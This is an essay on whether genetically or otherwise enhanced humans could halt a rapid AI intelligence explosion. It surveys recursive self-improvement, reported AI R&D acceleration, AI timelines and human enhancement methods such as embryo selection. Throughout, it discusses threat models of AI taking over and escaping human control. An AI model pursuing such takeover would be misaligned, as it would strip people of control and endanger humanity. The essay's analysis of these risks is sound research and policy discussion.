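# Could a superintelligent human halt the growth of machine intelligence, and would they?

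## What the question means and what a halt would require

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines became good enough to design better machines. Many people who expect one also fear it, because they doubt that anybody could control the result. One remedy they have discussed is to make some humans far more intelligent than anyone has ever been. The hope is that these people would understand the danger better than their contemporaries, look for the projects that might set off the explosion, and shut them down. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "superintelligent human" means and what such a person would have to shut down.

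### Good's argument

The idea of the explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing breaking German codes in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than any person could, its successor could do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. He called the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent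 machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who repeat Good's line tend to drop this proviso.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later turned the reasoning into premises that can be argued about separately. He supposes that every machine can build a successor at least δ times as capable as itself, with δ greater than 1. After n generations, capability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With gains of 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, which might pass quickly if the designers are fast computers. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent, which is too little for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself, though he still finds steady gains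 plausible.

For most of the time since 1965 nobody could test any of this, but now there is some evidence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) restates Good's loop in current terms: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which produces more capable AI. The key question is whether the loop speeds up even when the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. The report it discusses is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably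 explains most of the gain. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is well short of an explosion, but the first half of Good's loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, seems to be running.

### Vinge's case that nobody can prevent it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the event its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he saw two broad ways it could happen. Engineers could build a machine that is superhumanly intelligent by itself, or people could become more capable through computer networks and ever closer links between brains and machines, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought amplification was probably easier, because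 evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge saw amplified humans as another route to the same singularity, not as guards against the machines. He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly the safer route, but came away unsure. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

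Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic. A country that bans the work gives up that advantage and only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

Others have independently reached the same conclusion. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such machines, because abstaining would raise the chance that a foreign power built them first. Good reached a similar view late in life. His 1965 paper opened with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat obtained, Good suspected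 that "survival" should read "extinction", and wrote that international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

This is a strong argument against a ban that binds some competitors and leaves others free. It has much less force against a lasting stop to work that would make AI more capable, enforced on everyone who could do that work, because there would be no "someone else" to continue it. Vinge assumes, without proof, that nobody will have the means to enforce such a halt. His claim about frightened governments is also weaker than it looks. If every contender believed that the winner would die along with the losers, there would be no prize for coming first, and he never explains why they would go on racing. One answer is that they would not all believe it. Chalmers leaves more room for a halt. He lists "active prevention" by legal, financial and military means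 among the things that could block an intelligence explosion, and doubts only whether it could work indefinitely. A superintelligent human is a candidate for the enforcer that Vinge's world lacks.

### Who counts as a superintelligent human

A standard deviation measures how widely a trait spreads around its average. Intelligence scores roughly follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of people within one standard deviation of the average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so an IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above average. About one person in 30,000 reaches that level.

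On the modest reading, a "superintelligent human" is someone slightly more intelligent than anyone so far. In a normal distribution, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the mean, which predicts roughly eight such people alive today. People nearly as intelligent as a superintelligent human in this sense have presumably always existed, and none of them has halted a major technology, though probably few of them tried.

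*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by a researcher who writes as tsvibt, sets a more ambitious target: creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. Human intelligence amplification covers any method that makes living or future people much more intelligent than they would have been. One person in a trillion would reach the target level, a nominal IQ of 205, and the odds are about a hundred to one against even one such person being alive now. Tsvibt chooses this level on the grounds that handling advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available, and that going higher would add risk for no clear need.

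Standard deviations measure how rare a person's level of intelligence is, which is a poor guide to what that person could accomplish. Nobody can calibrate a test for a score that no one has ever had. A person at seven standard deviations would also be far less intelligent than the superintelligent machines people fear. Chalmers reserves the word "superintelligence" for a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To stop such machines, superintelligent people would almost certainly have to act before the machines exist.

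The third possibility is an emulated brain, a computer simulation of a scanned human brain that is detailed enough to reproduce the person's behaviour. Its great advantage is speed. An emulation running at a thousand times human pace would have almost three years to think in a single day. Vinge imagined a factor of a million, and called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed amounts to depth, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Speed might still help a lot in policing AI projects, because there would be many records to read. But inspections and court cases would take as long as they do now, and the emulation would need the same sort of computers that a halt is supposed to control.

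The number of enhanced people also matters. A single enhanced person has one body and one working day, though an emulation could be copied. A small group could plan and act together, perhaps in secret, but that also makes it alarming. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) warns that when only a few people have access to an empowering technology, a minority may capture it and escape society's control, or may drift away from everyone else's morals once they have it. This is the same worry as Vinge's sinister elite. tsvibt therefore emphasizes wide access and large numbers. An AI researcher can dismiss one brilliant critic, but would find it harder to carry on if a great many people who were plainly smarter and better informed almost all said that the work was too dangerous.

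A whole generation could also change by a smaller amount. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* considers a case where a random tenth of the population gains half a standard deviation, or about seven IQ points. The number of people with an IQ of 160 or more then rises by a factor of about 1.6, but they would be similar to very bright people who already exist.

### What there would be to stop

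A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. The usual measure of its scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Regulators took an interest in training compute because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, larger training runs have produced more capable models, and some of the capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dangerous. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also describe an American framework, since withdrawn, that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

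AI chips perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 such chips about 290 days, or 100,000 of them about a month. Ten thousand chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which is why people who want a halt usually look at the hardware first.

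Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, as Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. When Europe drafted its AI law, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much more of their improvement from later stages and from data that other models generate, and legal counts of compute often leave out the compute used for these.

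Producing one answer with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so hardware far too small to train a leading model may be enough to run one. The amount of compute used to run a model also affects what it can do. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute ran leading models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and found that raising the limit on compute per task let them solve harder problems. A halt that covered only training would therefore leave some room for existing models to achieve more, including in AI research.

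It also matters who holds the model's weights. Some companies keep them on their own servers and can switch the model off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the models, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

### The six conditions

For enhanced people to bring about a halt, six things have to be true:

1. They exist, and are old enough to act, before the explosion starts.
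2. They want a halt, and would not rather join the race.
3. They can find the dangerous work, including work that its owners hide.
4. They have the power to stop it once they find it.
5. They stay ahead of the spread of computation, as chips get cheaper and better methods need fewer of them.
6. They can keep all this up for as long as the danger lasts.

Supporters of amplification do not claim to have a method for halting AI progress. tsvibt lists a hard stop among the things no one knows how to achieve, along with persuading nearly everyone for a hundred years not to build the machines. Supporters blame a shortage of good ideas and are betting that smarter people would find them. A less demanding version of the plan requires only a temporary halt. As tsvibt understands Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, the main hope is that very intelligent people would solve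 alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want even when it is more capable than they are. The halt would then have to last only until they succeeded, but somebody else would have to hold AI back until the enhanced people were ready to take on the problem.

A plan can be likely to meet each of the six conditions and still probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 53 percent, and at 70 percent each, it is 12 percent. For even odds overall, each condition needs to be about 89 percent likely.

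This kind of sum tends to favour the sceptic, though, because people usually judge each step by itself and then multiply. The multiplication is exact only if each figure takes the earlier successes into account, and these steps are related. Somebody clever enough to uncover hidden projects is probably also better than most at winning allies and at foreseeing where the next project will appear. Suppose there is an even chance that great intelligence helps a great deal in practical affairs. If it does, conditions three to six are each 95 percent likely; if it doesn't, each is 65 percent likely. The average is still 80 percent, but the probability of meeting all six conditions is now about 32 percent. If all six were always met or missed together, it would be 80 percent.

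Some of the requirements for a halt conflict with each other. An enhanced generation large enough to have political influence will include people who disagree about AI, and some who go to work on it. The worst conflict is over time, because the kinds of enhancement that would help most with finding and stopping dangerous work are probably also the slowest to arrive, and even a child born with every genetic advantage would take years to reach adulthood.

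## How a superintelligent human could be made, and whether there is time

There are about half a dozen proposals for making people much more intelligent. Parents can already buy the weakest, testing several embryos and picking the one with the highest intelligence predicted from its genes. The others depend on discoveries that nobody has made, and the most promising of these would work only on people not yet born.

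*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), opens with a table comparing the options. Benson-Tilsen says the numbers in the table are made up, so they can't settle anything. For the genetic methods, a short calculation gives a better idea of what might be possible.

### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of common genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants in one person's genome to predict that person's intelligence.

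Researchers usually describe the accuracy of a score by the share of variance it explains, which means how much of the variation between people it accounts for. The square root of that share is the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about 0.35, where 0 would be useless and 1 would be perfect. The benefit of choosing by such a score is then

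expected gain = selection strength × correlation

Selection strength is how far the chosen genome's score lies above the average score, in standard deviations. The gain is also measured in standard deviations, so multiplying it by 15 converts it to IQ points.

Suppose a couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has ten embryos and implants the one with the highest score. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. But siblings resemble each other, so their scores spread only about 0.7 times as widely as the whole population's. The selection strength is therefore 1.54 × 0.7, or about 1.08. Multiplying by 0.35 gives 0.38 standard deviations, or between 5 and 6 IQ points.

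Adding more embryos brings diminishing returns. With the same score, the best of a hundred would gain about 9 points and the best of a thousand about 12. The writer Gwern Branwen explains in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) that after ten embryos the next one has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, but after a thousand the chance is one in a thousand, and any improvement is likely to be tiny.

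Real patients also lose embryos to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. Branwen calculated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose the top embryo of ten would gain about 3 points if none were lost. When he modelled the losses in two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other.

The scores have improved since then. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* presents one that explains 16.4 percent of the variance in a test of reasoning, a correlation of about 0.41. If it worked equally well between siblings, the best of ten embryos would gain 6 or 7 points. It may work less well, because a score can pick up things other than the direct effect of genes. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up genes that were merely common in well-off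 groups. Such genes don't predict which of two siblings will be brighter, so researchers have to check the score on pairs of siblings. The new predictor's developers did this with 4,642 pairs. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, points out that scores for cognitive and behavioural traits often shrink substantially in this test. A drop of a fifth in the correlation would reduce the gain by a fifth.

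Companies now advertise much larger numbers. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the startup projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the distance between the highest and the lowest, parents who choose the highest instead of a random embryo gain only half of it, about 7 points. Even that gain requires a correlation of about 0.44, slightly higher than the new predictor's. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that fertility doctors and geneticists are urging caution. Even if the company is right, a gain of 7 points will not produce a new kind of person.

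### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Repeating selection makes it much stronger. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn ordinary cells into stem cells, grow eggs and sperm from them, fertilise the eggs and keep the best embryos. It would then turn those embryos back into stem cells and begin again, and only the last round would lead to a pregnancy. Branwen thought that a dozen rounds might raise a trait by many standard deviations in perhaps a year, once the technique worked. He guessed in 2016 that it was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

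tsvibt prefers a variant that repeats only meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number to make an egg or sperm. By tsvibt's very rough estimate, this could deliver more than ten standard deviations of selection in a few months for about $100,000, provided that someone first learns to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish. For a score that explains 12 percent of the variance, the *Overview* rounds the correlation down to one third. Ten standard deviations of selection then produce a gain of 3.3, or 50 IQ points. (The factor of 0.7 for siblings doesn't apply, because the ten standard deviations already refer to the spread in the whole population.)

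Fifty points is a huge change for one family, but it would raise an average child only to an IQ of 150, and about one person in 2,300 already has an IQ that high. Reaching tsvibt's target of 205 from average parents, using the same score, would take roughly twenty standard deviations of selection. A laboratory could instead start with a couple whose children would average 155 without any help, but there are very few such couples.

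The economist Robin Hanson doubts that gains would continue once people had taken the easy ones. This objection applies only partly to genetics. If 1,000 variants affected intelligence equally, and the better and worse versions of each were equally common, a genome with the better version everywhere would score about 45 standard deviations above average. The number is so large because most of these small effects cancel out in ordinary people, and none would in this genome. Selection would therefore still have good variants left to add at twenty standard deviations.

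The variants' effects might still not add up as predicted. The usual scores assume that each variant contributes the same amount regardless of the rest of the genome, and nobody can check this at seven standard deviations because there is no one at that level to test. Evolution gives another reason for doubt, which the *Overview* calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change that raises intelligence and didn't, the change probably had a drawback. That drawback may no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy is less of a handicap where food is plentiful. But the drawback could also be a disease that nobody notices until the children are grown. Hanson's doubt is a much stronger objection to an IQ of 205 than to one of 150, since plenty of healthy people have an IQ of 150.

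A problem in cell biology currently blocks the method. As tsvibt explains in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a cell with an excellent genome can't necessarily grow into a healthy baby, because it also needs the right epigenomic state, the set of chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire these marks as they develop naturally. Nobody fully understands how to give them to a cell after repeated rounds of laboratory culture.

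tsvibt considers several solutions plausible within two decades, and thinks the whole effort would probably need much less than a Manhattan Project. But tsvibt is not a biologist, says so, and admits to having met "layman's optimism" in the field and in the mirror. Branwen is more hesitant and thinks it might take decades. He recalls that everyone expected human cloning long ago, yet as far as anyone knows it has never happened.

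### Editing genes and choosing chromosomes

Editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of a stem cell that will later help to make one. Tools such as CRISPR cut the DNA at a chosen place or alter a single chemical letter. Editing can introduce variants that neither parent carries, so in principle the gain in intelligence has no fixed ceiling. But each edit adds very little, so a large gain needs a great many edits.

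Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A variant can predict intelligence merely because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects it. Selection still works because it usually picks up both variants. Editing only the predictive variant would not raise intelligence, and may create a combination that has never existed in a living person. Every edit also risks damage elsewhere in the genome, and cells pick up further mutations while they grow in a dish. Some of the mutations that help cells thrive there are associated with cancer.

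*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, September 2026) reported that Origin Genomics, a New York company, was using cells to test its technology for repairing disease-causing genes. The company hopes to show that the benefits of using it in embryos outweigh the risks. This work is still far from making hundreds of small edits to a healthy embryo.

Chromosome selection would require no editing. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on one, usually a mixture of both. If a laboratory could always pass on the copy with the better score, it would make 46 choices, 23 for each parent. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so if all the chromosomes mattered equally, the selection strength would be 0.56 × √46, or about 3.8. With a correlation of 0.35, that is a gain of about 20 IQ points, compared with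 5 or 6 for picking the best of ten embryos. Picking a whole embryo gains less because its good chromosomes come with its bad ones.

Using more donors would make the method stronger still. Chromosomes taken from natural sperm or eggs might also arrive with the right epigenomic marks, which would avoid the main obstacle to the other powerful methods. But nobody can assemble a chosen set of intact human chromosomes. They are too small to pick up and move easily, the usual sorting machines would probably break the DNA, and the DNA in sperm is packed so tightly that it is hard to reach. tsvibt lists these problems as examples of how a simple idea fails once someone tries to plan the experiment.

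### Changing adults

An adult method would avoid the long wait for children to grow up. The most direct one would edit favourable variants into the brain cells of living people. The *Overview* optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. An adult has already passed through the periods of easiest learning, many of the relevant genes are no longer active, and many cells would never receive the edits. The editing molecules are also hard to get into the brain and can damage DNA once there. If the method worked as well as tsvibt thinks it could, someone with an IQ of 160 would end up between 190 and 205. Of the adult proposals with a numerical estimate, only this one comes near the target, and as of 2026 no one has a clear way to do it.

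Brain interfaces use electrodes to read and write signals in the brain. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and tsvibt thinks a major improvement in problem-solving would probably need more than a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so adding more is dangerous. A link to a computer might not help much with thinking, since no one knows how to write software that does something useful with a half-formed thought. tsvibt is more interested in connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, because neurons already work with other neurons. Joining two people might need far fewer connections, though it is unclear how much better the pair would think.

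Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to AI development, make a similar point about information in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book. A screen already puts information into the brain quite efficiently, through the eyes. An interface would have to load knowledge in the form the brain uses to do better, and scientists are far from understanding that form. Today's implants let paralysed people type and move a cursor, but don't make anyone more intelligent.

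Enhancing adults is not necessarily quicker either. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), tsvibt compares the evidence available for each approach. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which tsvibt takes to mean a machine capable enough to improve itself and probably take over the world. Reprogenetics means deliberately influencing the genes that children are born with.) Reprogenetics can draw on billions of living people for evidence about which genes go with intelligence. Adult treatments have no comparable source of evidence. Researchers would treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year for new habits of thought to develop, and have one data point. Animals can help test whether a treatment is safe, but there is no good way to measure whether it has made a mouse more intelligent in a sense that carries over to people. tsvibt expects adult enhancement to take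 decades without a very large research programme, and would consider joining one if it existed.

Reprogenetics also has customers. Millions of babies have been born through IVF, and the tools for reducing a child's risk of disease are almost the same as those for raising intelligence. Nucleus, for example, says it screens for around 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts traits (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). Parents who care only about disease will therefore pay for much of the development, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to buy an implant with a million electrodes.

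### Emulating a brain

Brain emulation has more potential than any other method because programmers could try to improve the emulated brain as well as speed it up. But no one has a sound estimate of how much cleverer such a brain could become.

Scientists understand a fair amount about what happens inside a neuron in under a second. The *Overview* points out that they know much less about processes that take more than about five seconds, and that real thinking depends on these. Testing part of an emulation is also hard, because nobody is sure what the part should do by itself, and testing a whole-brain emulation would be extremely expensive. tsvibt expects emulation to take longer than reprogenetics.

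A worse problem with using emulation to stop AI is that a half-finished emulation could itself be a major advance in AI. It would show engineers how some part of human thinking works without yet producing a person. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about brain interfaces, because AI researchers might use a partly decoded brain before biologists finished decoding it. Embryo selection carries much less of this risk because it copies what nature already does, without anyone having to understand how the brain works, but its slowness cancels this advantage.

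### The calendar

If a laboratory had a perfect method today, the first children would be born in 2027 and turn twenty in 2047. If it first needed ten years to solve the epigenomic problem, half the time tsvibt allows, they would turn twenty in about 2057. If it needed the full twenty years, they would turn twenty in about 2067. An unusually gifted child might start to contribute at fifteen, though probably not to enforcement.

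Checking the results could cause more delay. *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of thousands of British children, which found that common education-related genetic variants are more strongly linked to IQ at age 16 than at age 4. A regulator who wanted to see how the first group turned out might therefore wait until they were teenagers before allowing thousands more. tsvibt thinks a full trial of this kind is probably unnecessary, because people already alive have provided the evidence on the genes. That argument is reasonable on whether the variants raise intelligence, but less convincing on whether a child produced through years of unfamiliar laboratory procedures would become a healthy adult. Animal tests could answer some of that second question.

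Most recent AI forecasts are for much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of them think a "superhuman AI researcher" is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

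Their main evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that AI's contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Several simple extrapolations from trends such as the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

These forecasts change a good deal. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight change. Even their most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they inferred three months later. The forecasts may be wrong again, in either direction, but every one of these revisions has made the expected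 date earlier.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimates a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

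Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a chance of around 20 percent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better through improved methods alone, without more chips. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for this is strong enough yet. But his median date for full automation is 2040, and someone who turns twenty that year is already six. Even on his forecast, strongly enhanced children would more likely than not grow up too late.

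### How much room there is for doubt

tsvibt concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within fifteen years. But the *FAQ* denies that anyone should be very confident that it will. Current AI systems, it argues, have got most of their abilities by learning from vast amounts of human work. They know a great deal but need many more examples than people do to learn something new, and they are worse at inventing good concepts. Their rapid rise may therefore reveal less about the distance to AGI than it seems to. tsvibt also expects AI to do little for the most important kinds of research, because a shortage of programming was never what held them back.

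METR's report weakens this last argument. If the estimate is right, the speed-up applies to overall progress in capabilities, not just to writing code. tsvibt could still reply that speeding up the current approach won't help if it is the wrong approach. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to count on having thirty years.

The case for working on enhancement doesn't need that much confidence, though. tsvibt imagines that AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The chance that it hasn't arrived after thirty years is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is 4 percent. A forecast could also put most of the danger in the near future, with a 60 percent chance that AGI arrives within two years and, if it doesn't, a 5 percent chance in each later year. The chance of reaching 2056 without it is then a little under 10 percent.

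tsvibt uses the same model to work out what faster research would be worth. If enhanced people could end the danger after forty years instead of fifty, the benefit would be the probability that AGI would otherwise have arrived in the decade between. That is about 5 percentage points at the lower rate and 1 point at the higher. Either would be very valuable if the alternative is extinction, but the calculation assumes that enhanced people, once they exist, really do end the danger. It supports funding the research. It offers little support for the prediction that an enhanced person will arrive in time to stop the explosion, which on these numbers is the unlikely case.

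### Why ordinary people would have to act first

Yudkowsky and Soares favour human enhancement but don't think enhanced people could win a race against machines. They compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but nobody could have finished it before the car, even with a twenty-year head start. Engineers can redesign, enlarge and copy an AI, while a human brain has to fit in a skull and grow at its own pace.

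Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that feels right, much as alchemists were sure they were close to making gold. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop being overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such people to keep roughly ordinary human motives, though they admit that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They also acknowledge that they aren't experts in biotechnology and that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

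Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement can't run alongside AI development. Many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, and they wouldn't have that long in an arms race. AI tools that fall short of human intelligence might speed up the biotechnology, but they can't make a child grow up in five years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to shut down the leading AI companies first, and they would be happy to do this with people who dislike human enhancement altogether.

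tsvibt disagrees with them less than the argument about dates might suggest. The *FAQ* also makes a pause a top priority and asks what people will do with the time it gives them. If they do nothing, the same danger will still be there when the pause ends. tsvibt does mention one way that enhancement could slow AI down before any enhanced person grows up: a credible plan for abundance through smarter people would take away the main public justification for building AGI. But tsvibt presumes that the effect would be modest, because many of the people building it want money or power and would find another justification.

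Unless AI takes much longer than most of these forecasters expect, or somebody soon finds a way to enhance adults, ordinary people will have to notice the danger and stop it with the institutions and abilities they have now, before the superintelligent human in the original proposal could do so. The halt would have to last around thirty years, to allow for a decade of laboratory work and then for children to be born and grow up. By then the inspectors, laws and agreements between governments would already be in place, and an enhanced person could at most maintain the halt, improve it or find a safe way to end it. But each year that researchers cut from the development of enhancement is one year less that ordinary people would have to maintain the halt by themselves.

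## Whether enhanced people would want to stop machine intelligence

Even if enhanced people grow up before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, the plan only works if they decide for themselves that they want to halt AI. In *New cause area* (2026), a post that started an online debate about funding human enhancement, tsvibt accepts that the children "can and should do what they want". Supporters of enhancement are therefore predicting what very intelligent people would choose.

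tsvibt has argued both sides. The 2025 essay on why enhancement would reduce the danger from AI has a companion, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects every reason tsvibt could think of for expecting the opposite. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is existential risk, here the risk that AI wipes out humanity.) tsvibt doesn't believe many of these reasons, but admits that some of them give "some real pause". Both essays take it for granted that building AGI without first solving alignment would kill everyone. The companion also assumes that enhancement is open to all, so nobody can reserve it for people with good intentions.

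### Why they might want a halt

Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die. tsvibt infers that they would stop if they understood that their work would kill everyone, and that more intelligent people would be more likely to understand this. For example, if a new disease has a thousand cases and they double every three days, there will be a million within a month. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood is already frightened by the first thousand, while everybody else sees a small number. Knowledge can also make an invisible danger feel immediate. People recoil from a used needle because they understand infection, although they can't see a virus on it.

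The novelist Upton Sinclair observed that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. tsvibt agrees that very intelligent people can fool themselves too, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. For example, people very rarely jump off a roof sincerely believing they can fly.

The needle is a favourable example, though, because scientists settled long ago how infections spread, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a superintelligent machine would turn on its makers. Great intelligence helps a person follow a theory to its conclusions, but it may help less in choosing between theories that nobody can yet test. Even someone who sees the risk clearly could accept it without making any mistake in reasoning, for example if they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and expect enormous benefits otherwise.

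In the debate over *New cause area*, the commenter David T rejected tsvibt's argument that abundance from human genius would weaken the case for AGI. David T argued that people are building AGI not because clever humans are scarce, but because they think they can, and because they expect machines to arrive much sooner than the cleverest people and to be cheaper, easier to control and better at solving problems. tsvibt answered that the promised benefits matter most when somebody proposes a global ban. A single company can justify its work by saying that others will do it anyway. Under a global ban, defenders of AI can't use that excuse and have to argue that the public would lose cures.

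That seems right, but it makes the argument much narrower. Abundance would help the public support a halt but might do little to change the minds of the people building the machines, and tsvibt doesn't claim to know what would make them stop.

Better lives might also affect which clever children turn to AI. tsvibt suspects that bullying, bad schools and a lack of equals drive some of them towards ambitious projects they can pursue alone and without permission. Children with many equally clever friends might prefer to do science together instead of building a machine to do it. This is speculation, and tsvibt says the share of clever children whose upbringing pushes them this way could be 4 percent or 40.

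A large, visible consensus among more capable people might discourage AI's builders, as tsvibt hopes, but persuasion alone wouldn't produce a halt. Suppose 500 enhanced people have the skill to lead a dangerous project, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of deciding that it is safe. The chance that none of them goes ahead is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. The other 495 or so would have to be willing to stop people much like themselves, which takes more than disapproving of AI.

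### The reversal test

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way of detecting status quo bias, the habit of preferring things as they are merely because they are familiar. If people object to both raising and lowering some quantity, they are claiming that its present level is about the best one, and they should explain why it happens to be. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence.

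tsvibt applies it to intelligence and extinction in three lines. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction. It is implausible that the present level of intelligence is exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. tsvibt says that this isn't really a proof.

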